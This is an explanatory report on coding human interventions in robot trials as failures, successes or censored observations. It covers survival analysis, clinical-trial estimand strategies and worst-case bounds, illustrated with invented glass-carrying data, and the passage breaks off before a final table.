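# Counting human interventions as failures, successes or censored trials in robot testing

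## How a human stop leaves a robot trial without a result

To measure how often a robot fails, engineers usually give it the same task many times and count the successes and failures. Each attempt, or trial, begins from a prepared starting position and ends in success or failure if nobody interferes. But robot arms break things and can hurt people, so someone often stands by with a stop button, and some trials end because that person pressed it.

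Suppose a robot arm has to carry a glass across a table and set it on a tray. Eleven seconds in, the arm swings wide and the glass heads for the table edge. The operator presses stop, and the arm freezes a few centimetres short of the edge, still holding the glass. The operator writes "stopped, 11 s" in the log, puts everything back and starts the next trial.

When the human stopped the arm, it may have been about to carry the glass over the edge and drop it, or it may have been following a wide, awkward but harmless curve that ended at the tray. The video doesn't help much, because it shows the arm standing still from second eleven onwards. Calculating a failure rate requires knowing whether each trial failed, but this trial ended before it could either fail or succeed. The log records the time and the human's decision to stop the arm instead of an outcome.

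People decide whether to stop a robot by predicting what it will do. In *MILE*, a method for training robots from human corrections, Korkmaz and Bıyık (2025) argue that people step in when a robot moves quickly towards a glass jar at the edge of a countertop because they expect it to hit the jar. They argue that people are less likely to step in if the jar is plastic, because a hit would do little damage. Their model puts the probability of an intervention at Φ(A − B − c), where A is the value of what the human would do at that moment, B is the value the human expects from whatever the robot does next, and c is the effort of intervening. Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

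The formula leaves out the robot's actual next action because the human has to decide before seeing it. This is a modelling assumption, not a measurement of real operators. Under this assumption, a more fragile object or a stop button that is easier to reach leads to more stops in tests of the same robot. In their simulations, Korkmaz and Bıyık kept the share of interventions below 30% just by adjusting c.

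### Stops, failures and censored trials

A stop is any intervention, by a person or an automatic safety system, that ends the robot's autonomous operation before the trial reaches its natural result. In *LLM4Robot-Bench*, Yu, Meng and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model control two real arms in household tasks such as pouring marbles and handling jelly. A trial ended if an operator pressed stop or took over, or if the model commanded a movement beyond the arm's mechanical limits and the hardware halted by itself. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction for self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. They call a disengagement "passive" when the car detects a problem and hands over control, and "active" when the car notices nothing and the driver takes over.

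An observed failure is one that happened and that somebody recorded, so a glass that might have fallen doesn't count, however likely the fall looked. Test protocols don't always separate actual failures from possible ones. In *Evaluating the Impact of Adaptive Extended Reality on Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), participants steered a mobile robot through pick-and-place rounds, and the experimenters recorded a failure whenever someone triggered the safety stop because of an "actual or potential collision". Nobody can tell from the count alone how many times the robot hit something and how many times somebody only thought it might.

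Statisticians have long dealt with cases whose endings they did not observe in survival analysis, the study of the time until an event, traditionally a death or a breakdown. The rest of this report uses two terms from that field.

The hazard is the chance of an event in the next short interval, given that the trial is still running. Wang, Li and Reddy (2017), in *Machine Learning for Survival Analysis*, give the formal version, with T as the time of the event:

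h(t) = lim Pr(t ≤ T < t + Δt | T ≥ t) / Δt, as Δt shrinks to zero.

Strictly, this is a rate per unit of time. NIST's *Assessing Product Reliability*, part of an engineering handbook from the US standards institute, compares it to a speedometer reading, which can change the next moment. The important part is the condition after the bar, which limits the rate to trials that are still going. The hazard of dropping the glass is presumably zero while the arm is still reaching for it, and higher when the glass is hanging near the edge.

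A trial is right-censored if we know only that the event of interest had not happened by a certain time. Wang and colleagues write C for the time when observation ends. The analyst sees only the smaller of C and T, the time of the event, and knows which of the two it was. For the stopped glass, C is 11 seconds and T is unknown, since the event might have happened later or not at all.

Robot trials differ from the textbook cases because the failure might never have come. A fuel pump on a test bench will break eventually, so if the test ends early, the engineer doesn't know when it would have broken. A trial with the glass ends when the glass reaches the tray, and after that nothing is left to fail. If the operator stops the trial before then, we don't know whether the robot would have failed at all.

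Testers also need to name the event, because the same trial can be censored for one event and complete for another. In *survAIval*, Kowol, Bracke and Gottschalk (2023) ran drives in a simulator in which one person steered using only the output of an image-recognition network. A second person saw the real scene and could intervene, which ended the drive. They measured the time until that intervention, so a stop is normally the event in their data. In the glass example, the event is a failure, and a stop can prevent testers from observing it.

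### Why a stop is not a time limit

Many tests run for a time chosen in advance, and the engineers find out only at the end how many units have failed. NIST calls the resulting data Type I censored. Kowol and colleagues also set a time limit, ending every drive at 600 seconds if nobody had intervened. About 70% of their 160 drives produced no event.

A limit like that ends observation at 600 seconds whether the car is cruising or skidding. But an operator presses stop because of what the robot is doing, or seems to be doing, so the time of a stop can be evidence about the result that the stop prevented.

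A time limit can also be part of the task. In *PEAfowl* (2026), a test of two-armed manipulation, the robot fails if it hasn't finished within two minutes. A trial that runs out of time therefore has a result, because the definition of success included the deadline. The same protocol also counts a trial as a failure if the robot needs manual correction, but only the missed deadline shows for certain that the robot did not do what the task required.

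*PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) describes a benchmark in which an arm moves spoons, towels, scissors and batteries from one bin to another, and the operator may intervene only with a safety stop. It treats a timeout as right-censored, because "the policy was working when we stopped watching it", but counts the single pick that triggered a safety stop as an unrecoverable failure. Timeouts ended 64% to 89% of episodes, depending on the model. Safety stops ended 0% to 12.2% in the breakdown by failure type, although the headline table gives higher figures for some models, up to 18.6%. Classing timeouts as censored seems right. Classing every safety stop as a failure is a convention that records the operator's prediction as the result, which may be sensible in a cell where operators rarely press the button without cause.

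Without a fixed time limit, it is harder to tell a failure from a human stop. The first release of *ArmnetBench v0.1* (2026), with 2,518 robot trials on low-cost arms, had no standard time limits, so the operator judged when a trial was over. Some trials labelled "failure" will have ended with a dropped object, and others will have ended because the operator had waited long enough, which is really a stop.

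### Precautionary, timely and late stops

Human stops differ in what they prevent. A precautionary stop ends a trial that would have succeeded, while a timely stop prevents a failure. A late stop comes when failure is already unavoidable and only reduces the harm. For example, a glass may still fall, but from a slower arm or a lower height.

Shangguan, Chitale and colleagues (2026), in *PREFAIL*, found a way to locate the boundary between timely and late stops. Their robot carries an object on a flat plate at top speed and fails if the object slides off. They replay a failed run and trigger an emergency stop halfway to the moment of the fall. If the object stays on, they try again at three quarters of the way. If it falls, they try an earlier stop. They keep halving the gap until they find the last moment at which a stop still saves the object, which they call t_stop. They did this in simulation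 and on the physical robot, resetting the scene for each replay.

The procedure needs a run already known to have failed, which an operator in a live trial doesn't have. If the operator stops the arm while the glass in its gripper is still intact, the log entry and video will be the same whether the stop prevented a breakage or was only a precaution.

People sometimes stop a robot as a precaution. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), where people supervised a robot finding its way through an environment, an experienced participant stepped in for efficiency and said afterwards that the robot looked as if it would have corrected itself if they had waited. This is still a guess, because nobody saw how the run would have ended. Zhao and colleagues list similar cases among safety drivers, who take over because they don't trust the car in an unfamiliar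 traffic pattern or because the ride is uncomfortable. Automatic monitors can be worse. One existing failure detector that Shangguan and colleagues tried in simulation flagged every run that was going to fail, but about 61% of its alarms were on runs that were going to succeed, and it raised them when only about 18% of the movement was done.

Timely stops cause the opposite problem, which also occurs in medicine. Dyagilev and Saria (2015), in *Learning (Predictive) Risk Scores in the Presence of Censoring due to Interventions*, consider hospital software that learns from past records which patients are in danger. If doctors always treat some group of very sick patients in time, those patients never have the crisis, and the software rates their symptoms as harmless. Similarly, a robot can have a clean record because its operator stops every bad swing in time.

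A late stop still leaves a result, because the failure happened and somebody saw it, but nobody learns how bad it would have been. *Holosoma-Tracker* (2026), which reports trials of teleoperated humanoids, counts a robot caught by the safety gantry as having failed, just like one that hits the floor. Other trials should have been stopped but weren't. Zhao and colleagues point to dangerous situations that neither the car nor the driver recognises and that end without harm by luck, so those trials go into the log as ordinary successes.

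Some stops have nothing to do with the robot, such as when a shift ends or a visitor walks into the test area. Kowol and colleagues had their drivers choose one of four reasons for each intervention, including "intervening out of boredom". The *Holosoma-Tracker* protocol disregards any start that the operator ends within five seconds, treating it as an accident. These trials also lack a result, but there is no particular reason to think that they were going worse than the rest.

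The reason for the missing ending therefore matters, and it isn't always obvious. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) follows 2,031 events in which a driver took over from an assistance system while closing in on the car ahead. In 204 of them the observation ended at a planned limit of five seconds, and in 772 it ended because the recording lost the car ahead. That loss may be connected with how serious the situation was. If so, it would be informative stopping, which means that stopping depends on how likely the trial was to fail, beyond what the analysis adjusts for. The end of a shift can also lead to informative stopping, if an operator who wants to go home lets a good trial finish and cuts a clumsy one short.

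### One hundred invented trials

The following data set is invented. In 100 trials, the arm from the opening case tries to carry a glass to the tray. Each trial has three stages: the arm picks up the glass, carries it along the table edge, and sets it down. A dropped or broken glass counts as a failure.

| Stage | Trials at risk at the start | Observed failures | Stops at the end of the stage | Trials left |
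|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Pick up | 100 | 2 | 18 | 80 |
| 2. Carry | 80 | 4 | 16 | 60 |
| 3. Set down | 60 | 6 | 4 | 50 |
| All stages | | 12 | 38 | 50 completed |

A trial is "at risk" while it is still running and can fail. Both failures and stops remove trials from this group, so 80 trials enter stage 2 rather than 98.

Real operators press the button at any moment, but to keep the arithmetic easy, the example puts every stop at the end of its stage, after that stage's failures. A stopped trial therefore counts as at risk for the whole stage. This assumption is least comfortable in stage 3, where it means the operator pressed the button just before the glass stood free on the tray, so the stopped trial looks almost like a finished one. If a glass broke despite a late stop, the trial is counted among the 12 failures. The 38 stops include only trials in which the glass was intact when the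 arm halted.

The stopped share, s, is the share of all trials that end in a stop. In the table, 38 of the 100 trials do, so s is 0.38. The would-have-failed share, q, is the share of stopped trials that would have failed if they had continued. If 19 of the 38 would have ended with a broken glass, q is 0.5.

The log does not contain q, so more careful counting can't recover it. Another 1,000 trials with the same operator and the same kind of log would only give a more precise estimate of s. Without the stops, anywhere from none to all of the 38 stopped trials could have failed, and the table would look the same. Anyone who counts the stops as failures, as successes or not at all is therefore assuming something about q, even if they don't mean to.

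## Deciding which failure rate to estimate and what to record at each stop

Some uses of a failure rate don't require q. A manager deciding how many people should watch a row of robot arms needs to know how often somebody steps in, because needless stops take up that person's time too. An engineer who wants to send those people home needs to know what the arms would do without them, which depends on q. Both might ask for "the failure rate", but they need different numbers from the same 100 trials. Whether to code a stop as a failure, a success or a censored trial therefore depends first on which number is needed.

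Medical researchers face the same choice. A patient who gets worse during a drug trial may receive a second drug, called rescue medication, because withholding it would be unethical. Nobody then sees how the patient would have done on the first drug alone. The *Addendum on Estimands and Sensitivity Analysis in Clinical Trials* (2019), usually known as E9(R1), covers such cases. It is a guideline from ICH, an international council that harmonises the rules of drug regulators. An estimand is the exact quantity a trial sets out to estimate. An intercurrent event is something that happens after treatment begins and changes what the later measurements mean or whether they exist.

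A robot stop can change what a trial's outcome means or leave no outcome to measure. If the operator takes over and steers the glass to the tray by remote control, its safe arrival no longer shows what the arm can do on its own. If the operator halts the arm and resets the table, there is no arrival to measure. ICH describes five strategies for handling such events, and *CRT-Estimands Framework*, a 2026 extension for trials that randomise whole groups of people, keeps the same five.

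### What each strategy would mean for a robot

The composite strategy makes the event part of the outcome. A trial with the glass succeeds only if the glass reaches the tray and nobody stops the arm, so all 38 stops count as failures. This strategy suits the staffing decision and doesn't require guessing what the arm would have done next. *Habilis-β* (2026) similarly counts both timeouts and emergency stops as interventions in its hour-long continuous runs, because a person has to come and restart the robot either way.

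The drawback is that readers who see "failure rate" will think of broken glass. Qu and Lipkovich (2020), in *Implementation of ICH E9 (R1)*, argue that researchers should explicitly include such events in the definition of success. In their example, an arthritis trial, success means a specified improvement after 12 weeks without rescue medication. For the arm, the equivalent would be "delivered without a stop".

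Staffing also depends on how much of a person's time each intervention takes. *Practice Is Not Free* (2026) compared two rules for robot practice. In both cases, the robot's clock was paused while a person was helping, and the help was logged separately. The success rates were 78.7% and 65.6%, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. Human time per success was 2.3 seconds under one rule and 10.4 seconds under the other, although most of the 10.4 seconds had causes other than the rule.

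The treatment policy strategy uses the final result whether or not the event occurred. ("Policy" here does not mean the trained program that controls a robot's movements.) In robot testing, this means scoring the operator and the robot as a team, which gives the supervised failure rate, the share of trials that fail with the operator present and free to stop the robot. A company that plans to keep supervising its robots needs this rate.

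A team has a final result only if the trial continues after the stop. ICH rules the strategy out for events such as death, after which nothing can be measured. In the invented data set, the operator resets the table after each stop, so the log records how many glasses the team broke but not how many it would have delivered. To measure deliveries, the operator would have to finish each one by remote control or restart the arm from where it stopped.

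The supervised rate also depends on who is supervising. Qu and Lipkovich criticise the treatment policy strategy because patients in a drug trial change treatment by their own unwritten rules, which may not match ordinary practice. Robot operators also follow their own rules. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, novices waited for clear signs, such as the robot no longer moving, while one participant of intermediate experience gave a robot stuck against a wall 10 to 20 seconds to free itself. A supervised failure rate measured with one operator may not hold for another. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) reduced this problem by using a single operator and one fixed intervention rule for every method it compared.

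The hypothetical strategy concerns what would have happened without the event. For the arm, this is the robot-alone failure rate, the share of trials that would fail if nobody intervened. Anyone who plans to remove the supervisor needs this rate. ICH warns that the wording "if the patient does not take additional medication" is ambiguous, because the patient might have no access to the drug or might not need it. Similarly, "if the operator does not stop the arm" could mean that nobody is there to press the button, or that the arm never does anything alarming, which would make it a better robot than the one tested.

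*The estimands framework* (Kahan, Hindley and colleagues, 2024) therefore asks researchers to specify how the event would be avoided. A robot might run in an empty room, behind a barrier, or at half speed, and its failure rate could differ in each case. Even after choosing a scenario, the analyst has to predict results that nobody saw. Qu and Lipkovich would still use hypothetical strategies for most intercurrent events. ICH is more cautious, suggesting that regulators may more readily accept a treatment policy estimate when no reliable hypothetical one is available. Robot testers have an option that doctors usually lack. They can replace the glass with a plastic cup and let the arm fail, though the arm may handle a cup differently.

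The while-on-treatment strategy uses only what happened before the event. One of ICH's examples is the risk of an adverse reaction while a patient is still taking the drug. Similarly, someone deciding whether visitors may stand near the arm could ask how often it breaks a glass while running by itself. But early stops can keep the robot from reaching the hard part of the task. In the invented data, the robot broke a glass during pick-up in 2 of 100 trials and during setting down in 6 of the 60 trials that got that far. Stopping more trials during pick-up would leave fewer in which the robot could break a glass while setting it down. ICH therefore recommends reporting when the events happened alongside any while-on-treatment result.

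The fifth strategy, principal stratum, restricts the question to cases in which the event would not occur, or to cases in which it would. For example, a comparison of two robots might include only starting positions from which neither would alarm the operator. This strategy usually needs strong assumptions because nobody can directly observe which cases belong to the chosen group.

A single test can use several strategies. Qu and Lipkovich recommend choosing the strategy for each event by its cause, with a fixed order of priority for events that have more than one cause. In the PhAIL benchmark, Arkhangelskiy similarly counts a safety stop as a failure but censors an episode that the operator ends for another reason.

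### Why the end of a shift is a different problem

ICH contrasts a cancer patient who switches to another treatment during the trial with one who is still being followed when the trial closes, before the outcome has occurred. Switching is an intercurrent event, while the closing of the trial is administrative censoring, which ICH classes as missing data.

The distinction depends on how the event relates to the treatment. Patients also switch drugs in ordinary practice, often because the first drug isn't working, so researchers have to decide whether the switch is part of what they are evaluating. The closing date is only a feature of the study, so it doesn't change the question researchers are asking, but it leaves them without an answer that longer observation would have supplied.

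In robot testing, the equivalent of the closing date is the end of a shift or a power cut in the laboratory. The tester still wants to know whether the arm would have delivered the glass, and only has to account statistically for the unobserved outcome. A safety stop, by contrast, would probably happen in a supervised factory too.

Labels can hide this difference. ICH notes that "loss to follow-up" in a trial record may mean that a patient gave up on a drug that didn't work. Similarly, "session ended" in a robot log could mean that the operator gave up on a clumsy trial.

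The choice of analysis can also hide which question is being answered. Kahan and colleagues describe an asthma trial whose analysts treated all measurements after rescue medication as missing. Their statistical model in effect replaced those measurements with what would have happened without the rescue. Readers could easily have mistaken the result for the drug's effect with rescue allowed, because the researchers called it an intention-to-treat analysis, which normally includes all patients whatever happened to them. Similarly, when an analyst codes safety stops as censored, the target becomes the failure rate without stops, whether or not anyone chose it.

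### One robot with several success rates

In *Mulligan*, Ankile, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm at Stanford on three tasks: putting a pen into a holder with about a millimetre to spare, threading a nut onto a peg, and pressing a rope into two clips. In each training round, the arm attempted the task while an operator watched and could take over, and the researchers used the results to retrain the policy. They also tested the policies in separate blocks of 50 trials without interventions.

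During data collection, the operator and the robot together completed 98% of 1,009 episodes, and at least 90% in every round. Without interventions, the final policy succeeded in 76% of trials with the pen, 72% with the nut and 34% with the rope. Figures in the appendices imply that the operator corrected the robot in 135 of 191 episodes with the pen (71%), 129 of 178 with the nut (72%) and 415 of 430 with the rope (97%). These totals include only episodes that the robot began and that counted towards the training quota.

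A company that keeps its operators would look at the 98%, and one that wants to remove them would look at the 76%, 72% and 34%. The corrected share matters for staffing. The rope task shows how far apart these numbers can be:

| Round | Completed by robot and operator together | Share of frames under human control | Completed by the robot alone, after training on the round's data |
|---|---|---|---|
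| 1 | 100 of 101 | 44.2% | 3 of 50 |
| 2 | 100 of 102 | 41.6% | 5 of 50 |
| 3 | 100 of 102 | 38.0% | 11 of 50 |
| 4 | 100 of 111 | 35.7% | 15 of 50 |
| 5 | 88 of 88 | 39.3% | 14 of 50 |

The last column shows the basic policy. The 34% (17 of 50 after round 5) comes from a version that also scores several candidate movements and picks the best. The policies in the last column did not collect the data in the same row, and the starting positions differ too, so the table can't show exactly how much the operator added. But someone who saw only the team's results would not have noticed that the robot could hardly do the task alone in round 1, or that it later improved.

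The gap was even larger in a simulated test of HiL-SERL, an older training method. Towards the end of training, the operator took over in 85% to 96% of episodes and assisted success rose to 95%, but the policy's own success rate at the end was 2%.

The rope task also has two very different "intervention rates". The operator stepped in during 97% of the episodes but controlled the arm for only 36% to 44% of the frames. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (2026) defines the intervention rate by time:

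ρ = (1/N) Σᵢ (1/T) Σₜ 1[mₜ = 1]

Here N is the number of trials, T the number of time steps in a trial, and mₜ = 1 means that an intervention is active at step t. The inner sum gives the share of one trial spent under intervention, and the outer sum averages this over all trials. The stopped share s instead counts each trial that had an intervention, however short. Either measure can be useful, so *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) proposes that every published result come with a card that records the definition of an intervention as well as the rate.

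### Why Ankile and colleagues tested separately

Ankile and colleagues give four reasons for running separate, unassisted trials instead of counting each correction as a failure. Separate trials let them test every policy in a round from the same starting positions and compare policies pair by pair. They could also spread those positions evenly, whereas their collection method deliberately returns to positions where the robot has failed before. The trials also show where the robot fails, which guides the next round of collection, and they provide failures to learn from.

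The remaining reason matters most for counting stops. Operators step in before a mistake becomes irreversible, so they correct some episodes that would have succeeded without help, which inflates the failure rate.

Their results fit that explanation but don't prove it. Pooled over all rounds, the basic policies failed in 54% of unassisted trials with the pen, 49% with the nut and 83% with the rope. The shares of collection trials with corrections were 14 to 24 percentage points higher. Part of the gap must come from the harder starting positions during collection, and part may come from the last policies, which were tested unassisted but not used to collect data. The published counts don't show how much of the gap came from needless corrections.

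Even in unassisted trials, the operator could stop the robot before the time limit, which was eventually set at 40 to 57 seconds depending on the task. An early stop counted as a failure only if the operator recorded that the state was unrecoverable, for example because an object had fallen off the table. This rule is stricter than counting every safety stop as a failure, because the trial must already be lost. The operator still has to judge whether it is, but the researchers released videos of the trials, so others can check those judgements.

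### What to write down at each stop

Many robot studies record too little for any of these questions. *The Embodiment Gap in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) includes a reporting checklist with entries for stops, unsafe contact and recovery, and applies it to a published evaluation that gave success rates but no count of stops. The log entry from the opening example, "stopped, 11 s", is better than that, but most of the later methods need more. A fuller entry for the same invented stop might look like this:

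| Field | Example | Analysis that needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 11.0 s after the start | Survival curves, competing risks, failures per hour |
| Stage | Carrying the glass along the edge | Comparing the trial with others that reached the same point |
| Reason | Glass moving towards the edge | Choosing a strategy, separating safety stops from administrative ends |
| Operator | Operator B | Adjusting for different stopping habits |
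| Robot state | Arm position and speed, grip force, position of the glass | Weighting, and predicting the missing result |
| Distance to harm | 4 cm from the edge, moving at 20 cm/s | Estimating severity, judging the direction of bias |
| Recoverability | Glass intact and still in the grip | Separating late stops from precautionary and timely ones |
| Can the state be recreated? | Yes, from saved positions | Reruns and simulations |

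The operator should choose the reason from a short list immediately after the stop, before resetting the scene, because nobody can reliably reconstruct the details months later. If a strategy depends on the reason or timing of an event, ICH asks researchers to define and record those details accurately during the trial.

The log should record the robot's state and the distance to harm at the moment the operator pressed the button. An arm keeps moving while it brakes, so its resting position can make a stop look later than it was. It also helps to save whatever the operator could see, because weighting methods work only if the log contains what made the operator stop the robot. *Recova* (2026) describes a system for recovering from robot failures. Its session log records who or what was controlling the arm, where each episode began and ended, the outcome, and timestamped camera images. The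 log also keeps failed segments that the researchers exclude from training.

A rerun is possible only if somebody can recreate the state. In simulation, the recorded actions may be enough. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (2026) takes episodes in which faulty simulated physics threw objects about, replays the same actions with the fault corrected, and replaces the original results with the new ones.

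Recreating a physical scene is less dependable. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) tested a shirt-folding robot that succeeded in 13 of 20 trials. After the laboratory was reorganised, it succeeded in 0 of 8 from the same starting positions. A rerun is therefore more trustworthy on the same day, before anything in the laboratory has been moved.

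### Fixing the coding rule before testing

The invented example has 38 stops and only 12 observed failures, so the coding of the stops affects the result more than the broken glasses do. Someone who has already seen the data can pick the coding rule that favours the preferred robot, perhaps without noticing. Kress-Gazit and colleagues report that three of them watched a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then tip the cup over while putting it down. Two called it a failure and one a success, because nobody had specified whether the cup mattered. They recommend that someone other than the evaluator write detailed criteria in advance, which makes gaps easier to find.

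For stops, the written rule should give the strategy for each reason on the list, which reason takes priority when several apply, and a definition of "unrecoverable" that two people would apply the same way. It should also name who decides doubtful cases, preferably someone who doesn't know which robot was running.

The rule can also affect when operators stop the robot. They may wait too long if they know that every stop will count against it, or press the button at the first wobble if stops carry no penalty. Changing the rule halfway through testing could therefore change the trials themselves as well as how they are scored, and recoding the old log would not undo that.

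Smaller changes to how trials end can also make results hard to compare. In the nut task, Ankile and colleagues began with one time limit, let the operator decide when to end trials in rounds 1 to 3, and introduced a fixed limit in round 4, so they treat the robot's completion times as comparable only from round 4 onwards.

ICH warns that changing the estimand during a trial can make the trial less credible, and asks researchers to report whether they planned each analysis in advance, added it while still blinded, or added it after seeing the results. Testers can do the same when they meet a kind of stop they didn't foresee. Suppose an operator halts the arm because the glass was already cracked when the trial began. Before the testers code the trial, they have to decide whether a cracked glass belongs in the test and record when they made that decision.

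## Counting stops as failures, as successes or not at all

The invented log records 12 broken glasses, 38 stops and 50 deliveries in 100 trials. Counting every stop as a failure gives a failure rate of 50%, and counting every stop as a success gives 12%. Leaving out the stopped trials gives 12 in 62, or 19.4%.

Robot testers often count stops as failures. Yu and colleagues counted both operator takeovers and the arm's own protective stops this way. The test protocol for *Rho* (2026), a model that controls several makes of robot arm, also counts a safety stop as a failure. It requires the operator to end a run if further movement could damage the robot or anything near it, so the failure count can include precautionary stops.

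Counting only accidents is similar to counting stops as successes, though few testers would describe it that way. According to Villpress' *Tesla Publishes Most Detailed Safety Data Yet*, people using Tesla's supervised self-driving software have a major crash every 2.9 million miles, compared with every 505,000 miles for the average driver. Crashes that drivers prevent by taking over aren't counted, so the figure for the software describes the software and the driver together.

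### How far off each count can be

The robot-alone failure rate is an average of two rates, one for the trials that ran on and one for the stopped trials, weighted by how common each kind is. For the invented data:

robot-alone failure rate = (12/62) × 0.62 + q × 0.38 = 0.12 + 0.38q

More generally, it is f + sq, where f is the share of all trials that end in an observed failure. The formula holds if the operator affects the results only by ending trials. If an emergency stop jerked the glass out of the gripper, the stop would add a failure that the arm alone would not have had.

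Counting stops as failures treats q as 1 and gives f + s, which is too high by s(1 − q). Counting them as successes treats q as 0 and gives f, which is too low by sq. The table shows these errors in percentage points for different true values of q.

| Stopped trials that would have failed | q | Robot-alone failure rate | Error if stops are failures | Error if stops are successes | Error if dropped |
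|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 38 | 0 | 12% | +38 | 0 | +7.4 |
| 4 of 38 | 0.11 | 16% | +34 | −4 | +3.4 |
| 19 of 38 | 0.50 | 31% | +19 | −19 | −11.6 |
| 34 of 38 | 0.89 | 46% | +4 | −34 | −26.6 |
| 38 of 38 | 1 | 50% | 0 | −38 | −30.6 |

Both formulas contain s, so the coding rule matters little when stops are rare. *DiMuRe* (2026), a study of how robots recover from disturbances, counts a safety-stopped run as unsuccessful even if the objects end up where they should. One set of 40 runs had 36 successes and one safety stop, so the failure rate under this rule is 10%. Counting the stopped run as a success would make it 7.5%.

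The counting rule matters a great deal when every trial ends in a stop. *EndoRSI* (2026) describes a robot that steers an endoscope through a 10 mm hole in a silicone model. One early control program needed an emergency stop in 16 attempts in a row, so the researchers abandoned it instead of running the usual 21. They counted all 16 as failures. Counting the stops as successes would have given a dangerous program a 100% success rate, and dropping them would have left no trials.

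### What dropping the stopped trials assumes

Leaving out the stopped trials also assumes a value for q, though it can look neutral because it counts them as neither failures nor successes and gives a result between the other two. That result is d = f/(1 − s), the failure rate among the trials that weren't stopped. Rearranging gives d = f + sd, which is the formula for the robot-alone failure rate with q = d.

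Dropping the stopped trials is therefore correct only if they would have failed exactly as often as the trials that were not stopped. In the example, 19.4% of the 38 stopped trials, or about 7, would have had to fail. If q is larger than d, the resulting failure rate is too low by s(q − d).

Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, considers it rarely credible outside an ideal randomised experiment. It is hard to defend when an operator stops the arm because the glass is heading for the table edge. Testers can't detect the mistake from the log. Manski (2003) points out in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions* that data with missing outcomes can never refute the assumption, because they contain no information about the missing outcomes.

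### Bounds that need no guess about q

Since q is a share, it lies between 0 and 1, so the robot-alone failure rate lies between 12% and 50%. Manski recommends starting with worst-case bounds like these before considering what stronger assumptions would add. Econometricians call a quantity partially identified when the data and assumptions narrow it to a range but not to a single number.

The bounds are 38 percentage points apart because 38% of the trials were stopped. The log alone can't narrow that gap or make the middle of the range more likely than the ends.

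These bounds require no assumptions about q, but they still depend on an accurate log and on the operator not affecting the trials in other ways. They also describe only the 100 logged trials. Another 100 with the same arm and operator would give somewhat different numbers, so each bound needs an allowance for chance.

A common way to calculate that allowance is the Wilson interval. For X failures in n trials, with p̂ = X/n and κ = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its ends are:

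(X + κ²/2)/(n + κ²) ± [κ√n/(n + κ²)] × √(p̂(1 − p̂) + κ²/(4n))

The textbook alternative is p̂ ± κ√(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), but its actual coverage is erratic. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* that, in tests of 100 trials, this interval contains the true rate 95.2% of the time if that rate is 10.6%, but only 91.1% of the time if it is 10.7%. They found the Wilson interval's coverage much steadier, except for rates very close to 0 or 1.

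| Coding of stops | Rate | 95% interval, 100 trials | 95% interval, 1,000 trials with the same shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes | 12% | 7.0–19.8% | 10.1–14.2% |
| Dropped | 19.4% | 11.4–30.9% | 16.4–22.6% |
| Failures | 50% | 40.4–59.6% | 46.9–53.1% |

Allowing for chance at both ends, the 100 trials are compatible with robot-alone failure rates from 7.0% to 59.6%. This range may still be too narrow. The Wilson interval assumes independent trials, but *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that robot trials may be correlated because they share a set-up or an operator.

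### Why more trials don't close the gap

Running ten times as many trials would make every interval in the table much narrower, but the two bounds would stay at 12% and 50%, because about 380 results would be unknown instead of 38.

More trials can make a wrong answer look more certain. Suppose half of the stopped trials would have failed, so that the true rate is 31%. With 100 trials, the interval for the "dropped" count has an upper limit of 30.9%, just below the true rate. With 1,000 trials, the upper limit is 22.6%, and a reader would have no reason to suspect that the true rate is much higher.

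Because results vary by chance, robot testers need about 356 trials per robot to tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one, according to *Physical AI*. Missing results are a separate problem, which Manski says better data can reduce but more data of the same kind cannot.

One way to get better data is to stop fewer trials, as in tests with a plastic cup, because a lower s brings the bounds closer together.

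Testers can also find out how some of the stopped trials would have ended by recreating them and letting them run. Suppose they rerun 20 of the 38 and 8 fail. If the reruns are faithful, the testers now have 20 known failures and 18 unknown results, so the bounds become 20% and 38%. This is easiest in simulation. *RESCUE* (2026), which evaluates the alarms of automatic failure monitors, restores the simulator and the robot's control policy to a saved moment and tries different actions from there. It ran 128,340 of these branches.

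A less obvious method uses differences between operators. Manski gives the example of three doctors whose records put their patients' chance of survival at 0.4 to 0.7, 0.2 to 0.6, and 0.5 to 1. If all three groups of patients have the same chance, it must lie in all three ranges, so it is between 0.5 and 0.6.

Suppose that two operators had shared the 100 glass trials equally:

- Operator A saw 4 broken glasses and made 28 stops, so the bounds from those 50 trials are 8% and 64%.
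- Operator B saw 8 broken glasses and made 10 stops, which gives 16% and 36%.

If the testers assigned trials to operators at random, the robot-alone rate should be the same for both operators, and it must lie between 16% and 36%. This range is much narrower than 12% to 50%, and finding it required no guess about q. With only 50 trials per operator, though, sampling error makes both ends uncertain. If the two operators' ranges had not overlapped, that would have been evidence that their groups of trials differed.

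### Are the bounds too wide to use?

Worst-case bounds have long had critics. In 1954, the statisticians Cochran, Mosteller and Tukey proposed a similar worst-case calculation for surveys in which some people don't answer. By 1977, as Manski recounts, Cochran thought the resulting values too large to be useful. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) also criticizes bounds on a treatment's effect because they often include zero and so can't show whether the treatment helps or harms.

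Medical researchers do use extreme scenarios, but preferably when little data is missing. *Sedation, temperature and pressure after cardiac arrest and resuscitation*, the plan for a trial of care after cardiac arrest, would use them only if needed and expects fewer than 5% of the main outcomes to be missing. *Protocol for a systematic review and network meta-analysis of randomised controlled trials*, which concerns parenting programmes, warns that such scenarios may give unrealistic results when a lot of data is missing.

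The critics are right that 12% to 50% is too wide for many decisions. It is also unlikely that all 38 stops were needless, or that none were. But somebody who reports 19.4% instead hasn't learned anything more about the stopped trials. The extra precision comes entirely from an assumption, and *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) recommends reporting how much each assumption shrinks the bounds. For the glass trials, such a report might look like this:

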